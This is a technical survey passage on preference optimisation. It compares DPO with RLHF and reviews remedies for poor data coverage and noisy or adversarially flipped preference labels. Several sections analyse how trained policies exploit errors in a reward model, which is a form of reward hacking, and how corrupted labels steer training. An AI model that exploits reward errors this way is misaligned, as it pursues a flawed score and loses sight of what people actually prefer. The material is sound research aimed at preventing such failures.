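Here $\hat r$ includes the constant for each prompt. This is a generous assumption, because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

Even so, a policy can meet this condition and score minus infinity on the RLHF objective. Suppose the reference policy, and therefore the optimal policy $\pi^*$, gives nonzero probability only to $y_1$ and $y_2$. Consider a policy whose implicit rewards for both responses are $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}$ lower than those of $\pi^*$, so that its mean squared error is exactly $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$. Both probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}/\beta}$, and the probability they lose goes to $y_3$. At $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the rewards by 0.01 gives $y_3$ a probability of 9.5%. Because the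 reference gives $y_3$ zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

The infinity comes from the penalty, since a bad response given 9.5% of the time lowers the average reward by only a limited amount if rewards are bounded. Like the subset theorem by Xu and colleagues, the result doesn't show which policy training will find. But under a more realistic accuracy test, which checked only the differences between rewards, $y_3$ could again take 90% of the probability without any error on the data. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss instead of a logistic one.

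### Guarantees for DPO and for RLHF

With global coverage, DPO does have a guarantee. Writing $J$ for the RLHF objective under the true reward, Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}} \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}\big)$$

The DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so it can fall short of $\pi^*$ only if that reward is too low for the responses of $\pi^*$ or too high for the DPO policy's own. These errors are averaged over responses from the two policies, whereas $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ is averaged over responses from the reference policy. Switching from the reference policy's responses to those of the other two can multiply the squared error by $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for each policy, or $C_{\mathrm{glo}}^2$ in total, so the error itself can grow by a factor of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. With a constant of 50 and a typical reward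 error of 0.01, the limit on the shortfall is on the order of 0.5. The squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so offsetting a doubling of the constant takes about four times as many pairs.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues suppose that the reward model is just as accurate on the reference's responses, and add that its scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$ for every response. The log ratio of the RLHF policy to the reference is $\hat r/\beta - \log Z$, and $\log Z$ is at least the average of $\hat r/\beta$ over the reference's responses. Therefore

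$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] \le \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r]\Big) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The RLHF policy stays within a ball of radius $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage at that radius is enough. The shortfall is at most on the order of $C_\varepsilon \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error. Since $C_\varepsilon$ never exceeds $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, this guarantee is at least as good as DPO's, and it remains finite even if the reference policy never generates $y_3$.

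The new samples bring RLHF no extra judgements. They serve only to optimise the reward model's score and to measure the KL divergence.

### The bounded-reward assumption

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also apply to RLHF if the reward model could give $y_3$ an infinite score, because the RLHF policy would then move to $y_3$ as well. They consider this unrealistic because developers usually limit the scores.

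This seems fair as a description of practice, but as a comparison of methods it gives a safeguard to RLHF and not to DPO. Song and colleagues themselves show that DPO would have the same guarantee if one could discard every policy whose KL divergence exceeds $2R'/\beta$. In the theorem, the methods therefore differ in their control over drift. If something else could provide that control, neither a separate reward model nor online sampling would be essential.

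The control may also be too loose to help. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the radius is 20. For the reference (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), the policy with the largest divergence always gives $y_3$, and its divergence is 3.9. The ball therefore contains every policy, and the local constant equals the global one.

Bounded scores also don't prevent the exploitation of rare responses. Suppose every response is worth 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly except one, which it scores at 1. The reference policy gives this response once in 10,000 answers, so the mean squared error is only 0.0001. But at $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF optimum multiplies the response's weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and gives it 69% of the time. A DPO policy with the same implicit reward would do the same. The two methods differ most clearly when the reference probability is zero, which a softmax never produces, but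 both can fail when a response is merely very rare.

### The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent

A rather different objection concerns responses that the data do contain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from the log ratio $\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when a policy gives the chosen response more often than the rejected one. For the RLHF optimum,

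$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 20 times as probable as the chosen one, so that $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is about $-3$. With a reward gap of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum has $\delta_{\pi^*} = -1$, so the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair, a condition this example violates. They find that 45.5% of the pairs violate it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$.

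The "only if" part of the proof doesn't work. It shows that, for a pair that violates the condition, raising $\delta_\pi$ slightly above the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss. But if annotators always label a pair the same way, raising $\delta_\pi$ lowers the loss whether or not the pair violates the condition. The best-fitting reward gap is then infinite too, so RLHF with a fitted reward model would also increase $\delta_\pi$ without limit. If labels follow Bradley-Terry instead, annotators choose the better response in the example only 55% of the time, and the DPO loss for that pair is lowest at $\delta_\pi = -1$, which is also the RLHF optimum.

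*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) supports this reading. It derives identical policies for DPO and RLHF when both use the same maximum-likelihood reward and the same penalty strength, with no condition on the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. The condition that Yang and colleagues found therefore identifies pairs for which both methods would correctly, under their shared objective, leave the rejected response more probable, rather than pairs on which the methods differ. The 45.5% figure also needs careful interpretation. Across pairs, $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ has a standard deviation of 47, while the average reward correction is 0.2. Longer responses have lower probabilities, so much of that spread may reflect length rather than a bad reference.

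They are still right to warn that the DPO loss can fall while the rejected response remains more likely than the preferred one, and that a poor reference model makes this more common. Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which subtracts an extra amount from DPO's margin so that training keeps pushing the two responses apart for longer. They made a deliberately bad reference by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20% of the data, then trained on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 17.2% and CPO reached 27.6%. With the ordinary reference and a different judge, the gap was much smaller, with DPO at 25.1% and CPO at 26.6%.

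### Penalising drift with unlabelled samples

In Song and colleagues' theorems, drift from the reference policy separates DPO from RLHF, so they penalise it directly. Their hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) computes the usual DPO loss on the fixed pairs. At each step it also samples responses from the current policy, estimates the reverse KL by comparing their probabilities under the policy and the reference, and adds $\lambda$ times that estimate to the loss. This needs no reward model or new labels. If the penalty keeps the policy within the ball of radius $2R'/\beta$, HyPO has the same kind of guarantee under local coverage as RLHF.

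They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, with GPT-4 as judge. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, while the reverse KL fell from 69 to 49. For a model half that size, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and the reverse KL fell from 45 to 27. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average MT-Bench score was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO, so HyPO mainly prevented a decline. That run also penalised long responses, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the KL term alone. Sampling also added training time, and the chat run took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO.

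HyPO keeps the policy close to the reference policy but gives no information about which new responses are good, because nobody judges the new samples. The penalty depends only on how far their probabilities have moved from those under the reference policy. An excellent response and a useless one therefore incur the same penalty if they are equally probable under each of the two policies. In the earlier three-response case, HyPO would favour policy A over policy B without any information about the quality of $y_3$.

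HyPO's win rates were also below those reported for PPO. Song and colleagues infer from this that their theory may not explain everything online RLHF contributes, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### Caution about untested responses

Another remedy is to stay offline and treat a lack of evidence as a reason to hold back. Reinforcement learning theorists call this pessimism: score each policy by the worst that the data leave possible, then pick the best score. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to do this, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. They measure coverage of a policy by the average ratio over its own responses:

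$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) changes one line of DPO. If $z$ is the ratio of policy to reference probability, the implicit reward becomes $\beta(z + \log z)$ instead of $\beta \log z$, and the resulting margin is clipped. The extra $z$ comes from adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is $C^\pi$ up to a constant. At a ratio of 1,000, $\log z$ is 6.9, while $z + \log z$ is 1,007. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference. With both penalties, the limit is roughly 11 times. The overrated response that made up 69% of the RLHF policy's answers would then make up about 0.09%.

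In return, Huang and colleagues can guarantee that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. With $n$ pairs, rewards between 0 and $R$, and a suitably tuned $\beta$, the shortfall in average reward is at most of the order of

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\pi^*$ can be any policy chosen for comparison, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $V$ limits how far implicit rewards can differ, and the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$. Poor coverage of other policies doesn't weaken the guarantee for $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ is the reference policy, then $C^{\pi^*} = 1$, so with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than the reference policy.

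The limit $V$ is the same sort of assumption that Song and colleagues accept for RLHF but not for DPO. Huang and colleagues have a reasonable defence, since the optimal policy under their penalty satisfies such a limit. The factor $e^{2R}$ is a more serious concern because it grows from about 7 when rewards range up to 1 to about 22,000 when they range up to 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model itself.

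One of their examples shows both the benefit and the drawback of χPO's caution. With $n = 100$, the reference gives $a_0$ half the time, $a_1$ and $a_2$ 0.5% each, and $a_3$ 49%. The learner knows that $a_0$ has a reward of 0.5 and $a_3$ a reward of 0, and that one of $a_1$ and $a_2$ has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which. With 13% probability, neither appears in the 100 pairs, and the learner can only guess. If the guess is wrong, DPO at $\beta = 0.05$ gives the wrongly guessed response 99.5% of the time, while χPO gives it 5% of the time and $a_0$ 95%. Raising $\beta$ helps DPO, but even at the best setting it gives $a_0$ only about 83% of the time, partly because the policy then stays closer to the reference, which often gives $a_3$. If the guess is right, though, DPO's average reward is almost 1 and χPO's is only 0.53, because χPO suppresses a good response as firmly as a bad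 one when the data can't distinguish them.

A simpler way to add caution is to keep the DPO loss and add a supervised one. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives this combination by optimising the policy against an adversarially chosen reward model, one that fits the recorded preferences well but scores the policy poorly relative to a baseline policy. Solving this problem yields the DPO loss plus a term that raises the probability of the baseline's responses. This gives a theoretical reason for the supervised term, which also prevented the fall in refusals in the experiments by Razin and colleagues.

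Huang and colleagues object that the existing guarantees for this method need a convex set of candidate policies, meaning that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. Language models of a fixed architecture don't satisfy this, because there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces the average of two models' outputs. Without convexity, the method can fail on the four-response example. Suppose the only candidates are the DPO policies for the two possible rewards, which differ only in that the probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are swapped. If the data include neither response, both loss terms are equal for the two policies, so the supervised term cannot rule out the wrong one. The average of the two policies would give $a_1$ and $a_2$ equal probabilities, but it isn't among the candidates.

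Even χPO's guarantee depends on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. If preferences can form cycles, a policy is good only if no other policy beats it, and the data may not cover the responses those other policies give. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems in which the data cover a best policy well, but every offline method does badly on at least one, however many preference pairs it has.

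The table compares χPO with DPO on TL;DR, using a model with one billion parameters. It shows each method's win rate against a baseline, with GPT-4o as judge.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

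At the usual setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the difference is well within the noise. χPO has a very large advantage when training runs longer or the penalty is weak. Developers who can't measure quality during training therefore have good reason to prefer it, though it would add little on this task for those who can already choose $\beta$ well and stop in time.

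## How noisy preference labels worsen the weakness

All the failures described so far can happen even if annotators label every pair correctly. In practice annotators make mistakes, and offline training never generates the responses that might expose those mistakes. The harm depends on the kind of mistake.

### Kinds of label noise and how common they are

An annotator who misreads a question or clicks the wrong button produces a random flip, which is about as likely on one pair as on another. In a near-tie, two responses are almost equally good, so the label is close to random, but a wrong one does little harm. Systematic bias pushes many labels in the same direction, for example towards longer answers. Sometimes people have different preferences, so no label is right for everybody. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, add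 that the same person may judge a pair differently at different times.

Published noise rates mix these kinds of noise. The table gives rates that *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected from earlier papers. Each is the share of labels that disagree with a more trusted judgement, such as an expert's.

| Annotator | Data | Share of labels that disagree |
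|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench questions | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench questions | 15–34% |
| AI judges | TL;DR summaries | 22% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena conversations | 22–36% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | TL;DR summaries | 21–27% |
| Reward models | WebGPT answers | 35% |

These figures probably overstate how often annotators make mistakes, because the trusted judgement can be wrong too. Two annotators who each err independently on 15% of pairs will disagree on 25.5%. Near-ties also inflate the figures. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, the same model of annotators that DPO assumes, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless label.

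More recent figures suggest that noisy labels are still a problem. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates of more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Outside language models, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people's labels on two robot-hand datasets contradicted the true reward 55% and 60% of the time. Carelessness can't explain a rate well above 50%, because random guessing would be wrong only half the time. The annotators were probably judging something that the reward function did not measure.

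### How each kind of noise changes DPO's target

Let $P$ be the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and suppose that a fraction $\eta$ of labels then flip at random. The dataset records a win for $y_1$ if the annotator preferred it and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred $y_2$ and the label flipped:

$$P_\eta = P(1-\eta) + (1-P)\eta = P + (1-2P)\eta$$

Averaged over many labels, the DPO loss for this pair is $-P_\eta \log\sigma(m) - (1-P_\eta)\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = P_\eta$, so DPO learns the noisy probability instead of the true one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *ROPO*. The table gives the new target and, in brackets, the margin that DPO learns.

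| True $P$ | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.56 (0.24) | 0.52 (0.08) |
| 0.90 | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.74 (1.05) | 0.58 (0.32) |
| 0.99 | 0.99 (4.60) | 0.79 (1.35) | 0.60 (0.40) |

Flipping a fraction $\eta$ of the labels multiplies each preference probability's distance from 0.5 by $1-2\eta$, so flip rates below 50% weaken a preference but never reverse it. The effect is largest for strong preferences: with 20% flips, no target probability can exceed 0.8 and no margin can exceed 1.39, so a response that almost everybody rejects looks little worse than one that most people dislike.

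Label noise has a milder effect when it falls mostly on near-ties. Suppose annotators prefer the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\tau)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $\tau$ is a temperature. This is the Bradley-Terry model at $\tau = 1$, and choices become more random as $\tau$ rises. DPO then learns every gap divided by $\tau$, which gives the same optimal policy as using the true rewards with $\beta$ multiplied by $\tau$. When $\tau$ is above 1, the policy stays closer to its reference, but the learned rewards still rank responses in the same order.

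Annotator bias can reverse the ranking of two responses. If annotators judge longer responses as if they had one extra unit of reward, a long response that is really 0.5 units worse wins 62% of its comparisons, and collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence for the wrong ranking. By contrast, if people genuinely disagree and 60% of them prefer $y_1$, a target of 0.6 describes the population accurately and needs no correction.

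Shrunken targets alone shouldn't do much damage, at least for random flips. At $\beta = 0.1$, even a margin of 0.32 raises the ratio of $y_1$'s probability to $y_2$'s to about 25 times its value under the reference. But the calculation assumes that wrong labels average out, and many datasets have only one label per pair. If that label is wrong, the loss on the pair keeps falling as the policy moves further in the wrong direction.

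Liang and colleagues point out that DPO's weighting of pairs makes label noise more harmful. Suppose the policy's implicit rewards give the right response a 90% chance of winning. A correct label on that pair has a weight of 0.1 in the update, and a wrong label has a weight of 0.9 (both times $\beta$). If one in five labels on such pairs is wrong, the wrong labels contribute 0.18 to the average weight and the correct ones only 0.08. The weighting, which normally concentrates training on pairs the policy ranks wrongly, then concentrates it on mislabelled pairs.

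More data can compensate for random label flips. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is flipped, the useful signal shrinks to $1-2\eta$ of its original size, so the number of pairs needed for the same accuracy grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. That is 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% noise, 6.3 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

### How much performance falls

Gao and colleagues measured the harm from noisy labels in a controlled experiment. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue, they fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model, sampled eight responses to each prompt and grouped them into four pairs. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth, using them to determine the correct label for each pair and to measure how often the trained model beat the fine-tuned model it started from.

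The noise took three forms: random flips, choices made at a raised temperature, and normally distributed errors in the reward scores. Below a noise rate of 30%, each further 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This steepening would be expected if performance depends on the effective amount of data, which shrinks towards zero as the noise rate approaches 50%. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat its starting point more than half the time. At 50%, where labels carry no information, it lost more often than it won.

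The three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters rather than the type. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion because it tested too narrow a range of types. Raised temperatures and normally distributed errors both put most wrong labels on pairs with nearly equal rewards, and their curves relating the chance of error to the reward gap have almost the same shape. None of the three types is a systematic bias, because the errors in the scores were independent of the responses' content.

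Stronger KL regularisation did not help and sometimes made the results worse. The calculation for near-ties suggests that this is because noise in their labels already acts like a larger $\beta$, and raising $\beta$ shrinks the learned preferences further. Increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did significant harm.

Noisy labels also hurt larger models. Liang and colleagues flipped labels in three public datasets and trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on each. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 90.6% to 82.7% for Mistral on UltraFeedback, and from 56.8% to 35.2% for Llama-2 on TL;DR. The flips were in addition to any noise already in the data. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong at random, flipping 40% would bring the total to 45%. Longer training also hurt, as one would expect if the model was memorising wrong labels.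 With 20% flips on TL;DR, Mistral's win rate was 56.8% after one pass over the data and 48.6% after three.

Im and Li offer a theory of when noise does little harm. In their model, prompts form two clusters with opposite preferred answers, and training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the policy ranks almost every new pair correctly until the noise rate is close to 50%. The gap between that noise rate and 50% shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N / N}$ with $N$ examples. If the clusters are loose or overlap, training needs far more data, and accuracy then declines almost linearly as noise nears 50%.

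Tests on Llama models fit the theory. The models were trained on statements about an AI's dispositions. They tolerated more noise on "willingness to make acausal trades" than on "desire to remove safety precautions", and their internal representations of the two kinds of statement were also farther apart for the first disposition. An instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters separated the statements best and tolerated noise best, while a model with 3 billion did worst at both.

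Accuracy here means giving the preferred answer a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Policies A and B from the earlier three-response example would have the same accuracy, so the theory doesn't cover drift to a third response.

### Wrong labels where the data are thin

Noisy labels and missing exploration could make each other worse. Suppose the starting model gives a poor response, $y_3$, 1% of the time. Among 100 pairs sampled from that model, about two will contain it. If $y_3$ should win 10% of comparisons against a good response, randomly flipping 20% of the labels raises its win rate to 26%. The chance that it wins both of its comparisons rises from 1% to about 7%. If it wins both, all the evidence about $y_3$ favours it, and DPO may make it common.

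Online training would probably correct the mistake, even with the same annotator making errors at the same rate. The policy would generate $y_3$ often, so many new pairs would contain it, and it would lose about 74 of every 100 comparisons with good responses. Offline training adds no new comparisons to outweigh the two early wins. Noise matters much less where the data are dense, because a response that appears in 50 such pairs has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning most of them. Comparisons on other prompts may also help if they share features with $y_3$, though, as in the earlier length example, those features may instead reinforce the mistake.

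Some theory supports this argument. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let an adversary inspect the data and change a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels. For policies built on fixed features, their limit on DPO's loss of reward contains a term proportional to

$$\sqrt{\kappa_\Pi}\,\sqrt{\alpha}$$

Here $\kappa_\Pi$ measures how poorly the data cover the features of the worst-covered candidate policy. Quadrupling $\kappa_\Pi$ can double the harm from the same wrong labels, and the term does not shrink as the dataset grows. For a cautious form of RLHF, the corresponding factor depends only on how well the data cover the policy used for comparison.

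But this is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that noise and poor coverage multiply. If the data cover every feature direction to at least degree $\xi$, the term becomes proportional to $\alpha/\xi$, and Zhou and colleagues conjecture that no method can improve on that. In their analysis, RLHF's advantage comes from caution about uncertain rewards rather than from new judgements.

Direct comparisons of offline and online training at the same noise level appear scarce. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) report results in *Provably Robust DPO* that allow a rough comparison, though they didn't design their experiment for it. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. On clean labels, DPO and PPO both reached an average reward of 0.99. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO fell to 0.88 and PPO to 0.78.

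Sampling new responses did not protect PPO, whose reward model had learned from the same corrupted labels. The gap between PPO and DPO is not strong evidence that DPO is better, since DPO's own average moved from 0.93 to 0.72 and back up to 0.88 during training. The result also does not count against online training with fresh judgements, since neither method had them.

Gao and colleagues sampled all their pairs from the starting model, so they varied noise but not coverage, and Im and Li leave the extension to online training open. For now, the claim that noise is especially harmful without exploration rests mainly on a plausible argument. A convincing test would vary both the noise rate and the source of the responses in the same experiment.

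### Relabelling without exploring

Regenerating data usually brings both new responses and new labels, but the labels can be improved without generating new responses. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority of five labels is wrong only 5.8% of the time. At 40% noise, the majority is still wrong 32% of the time.

Collecting five labels on each of 1,000 pairs takes as many judgements as collecting one on each of 5,000 pairs, which would cover more responses. Relabelling also doesn't help with responses that appear in none of the pairs, and it relies on labels with independent errors. Five annotators who all favour long answers will mostly repeat the same mistake, and an AI judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair adds nothing after the first label.

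Where people genuinely disagree, a majority vote hides the disagreement. If 60% of people prefer $y_1$, a majority vote among five of them picks it 68% of the time, and a large enough panel almost always picks it. Recording the share of votes instead would preserve the 60%.

Exploration produces pairs that contain new responses, but each new label is as unreliable as the old ones. Kim, Verma and colleagues similarly argue that iterative DPO reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses, whereas noise in preferences persists however much data one collects. The claim about noise is right for shared bias and disagreement, but too pessimistic about random flips, which average out as labels accumulate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that its scaling trend held under noisy labels, with a slightly looser fit, and suggests that the noise would average out with more samples.

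To show that exploration caused an improvement, an experiment needs a control run that collects the same number of new judgements on the old pairs. Otherwise cleaner labels might explain the gain.

### Whether a little noise can help

In theory, moderate noise can help by acting as a regulariser, because the reference policy loses its influence when every pair has a single, noiseless label. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels limits the best margin to 2.20, provided that the wrong labels average out.

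Conservative DPO (cDPO) gets the same effect without corrupting any data. Its loss gives each recorded label a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite label a weight of $\varepsilon$, which equals the average DPO loss under random flips at rate $\varepsilon$. If moderate noise were a useful regulariser, cDPO should often beat DPO on data without added flips. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, it did so in only one of six combinations of model and dataset, by about one point. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also found it worse than DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data.

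Experiments that actually flipped labels gave no better support for the idea that noise helps. DPO's win rate fell in all six combinations when the flip rate rose from 0 to 20%, and again from 20% to 40%. A few other methods improved at 20%, mostly by one point or less, which could easily be chance. Im and Li show that well-separated data can tolerate moderate noise, but not that the noise is beneficial.

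### Correcting the loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues correct for random flips in the loss itself. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$. Their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, which they assume is known. The formula resembles cDPO's with a minus sign in place of the plus, so it exaggerates each label instead of softening it. A correct label contributes $\hat\ell(m)$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and a flipped one contributes $\hat\ell(-m)$ with probability $\varepsilon$. In the sum of the two, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel and $\ell(m)$ remains. On average, then, rDPO minimises the loss that clean labels would have given.

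With 40% of the preference labels flipped on the film reviews, rDPO kept the average reward at 0.99. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true flip rate is unknown, the best setting tested was $\varepsilon = 0.1$, well below the 25% or more that others have estimated for the dataset. Perhaps many of the disputed labels involve near-ties, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for.

The correction works only on average. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every pair, so it also strengthens updates on wrong labels. As the margin grows, $\ell(m)$ approaches zero while $\ell(-m)$ keeps growing, so $\hat\ell(m)$ falls without limit. If each pair has only one label, a flexible model can therefore keep lowering the loss by fitting every recorded label, right or wrong, unless something else stops it.

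rDPO also leaves the coverage problem in place. Its guarantee requires the starting model's responses to cover the relevant features, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the policy need not converge to the optimal one, because the pairs come from the starting model rather than from the optimal policy.

Another approach uses a symmetric loss, meaning one for which $L(m) + L(-m)$ is constant. If labels are flipped at random at a rate $\eta < 1/2$, the average loss is $(1-2\eta)L(m)$ plus a constant. This has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss, so training doesn't require knowing the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) builds an offline method on this idea. It acknowledges that its analysis assumes the same noise on every pair, whereas real noise often depends on the pair, as with bias towards long answers.

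Symmetric losses can also discard information about how strong a preference is. ROPO adds the symmetric term $\sigma(-m)$ to the DPO loss. On its own, this term is lowest when the policy treats the majority's choice as certain, even if the majority is only 51%. Liang and colleagues, who developed ROPO, keep a small share of the DPO loss partly because softer probabilities may avoid discrimination against minorities.

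### Filtering out suspect pairs

Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose responses had similar reward scores. Keeping only pairs with a Bradley-Terry probability above 0.8 removed more than half of the data but still improved results for both kinds of noise that concentrate on near-ties. It did not help with random flips, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. Raising the threshold to 0.99 left too little data and worsened results in every case. The scores came from the same reward model that defined the true preferences, so a developer with a less accurate reward model should expect smaller gains.

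ROPO needs no separate reward model. It alternates between training the policy and removing the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, on the assumption that the policy will favour the other response in most mislabelled pairs. About 60% of the pairs removed using ROPO's own loss had flipped labels, compared with 34% using the DPO loss. The table shows win rates against the reference summaries on TL;DR, with GPT-4 as judge.

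| Method | Mistral-7B, no flips | 20% | 40% | Llama-2-7B, no flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 62.0% | 57.0% | 45.2% | 54.2% | 50.8% | 51.6% |
| cDPO | 59.4% | 56.6% | 49.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| rDPO | 62.4% | 54.4% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 49.0% | 46.0% |
| ROPO | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

ROPO outperforms DPO by a wide margin even without artificially flipped labels. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels are noisy, but other differences between ROPO and DPO could also contribute to the gap.

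ROPO, by contrast, generates new responses. For each pair it removes, it samples several answers from the current policy and pairs them with the original two responses, always marking the policy's answer as rejected. It keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. This adds on-policy responses without judging them, so the label is wrong when the policy's answer is better. For Mistral on UltraFeedback, this step raised the win rate by 1.6 points with no artificially flipped labels and by 0.4 points with 20% flipped, but lowered it by 0.4 points with 40% flipped.

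Filtering by loss can also remove correct labels where data are sparse. If the policy has wrongly come to favour $y_3$ and only one pair correctly marks $y_3$ as worse, that pair will have a high loss. The filter can't distinguish it from a mislabelled pair and may remove the only evidence against the mistake. It also keeps labels that express a bias the policy has already learned, because their loss is low.

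In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) select preference pairs during training. A small network chooses part of each batch according to the policy's current state, and they report that this improves robustness to noise. The method includes an "exploration network", but it explores which existing pairs are worth training on and adds no responses to the dataset.

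### Treating noise and overoptimisation together

Kim, Verma and colleagues make DPO cautious about the preferences themselves. They start from an estimate $q$ of the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and train against the least favourable probability within

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. At $\rho = 0.04$, a policy that favours $y_1$ on a pair with $q = 0.6$ trains towards about 0.50, which amounts to no preference. With $q = 0.95$ the target falls only to 0.91. This suits near-ties and disagreement, where confidence would be misplaced. It needs a usable estimate of $q$, however, and if a shared bias has pushed that estimate to 0.95, the method will mostly trust it. By design it treats the prompts and responses as reliable, so it does not address coverage.

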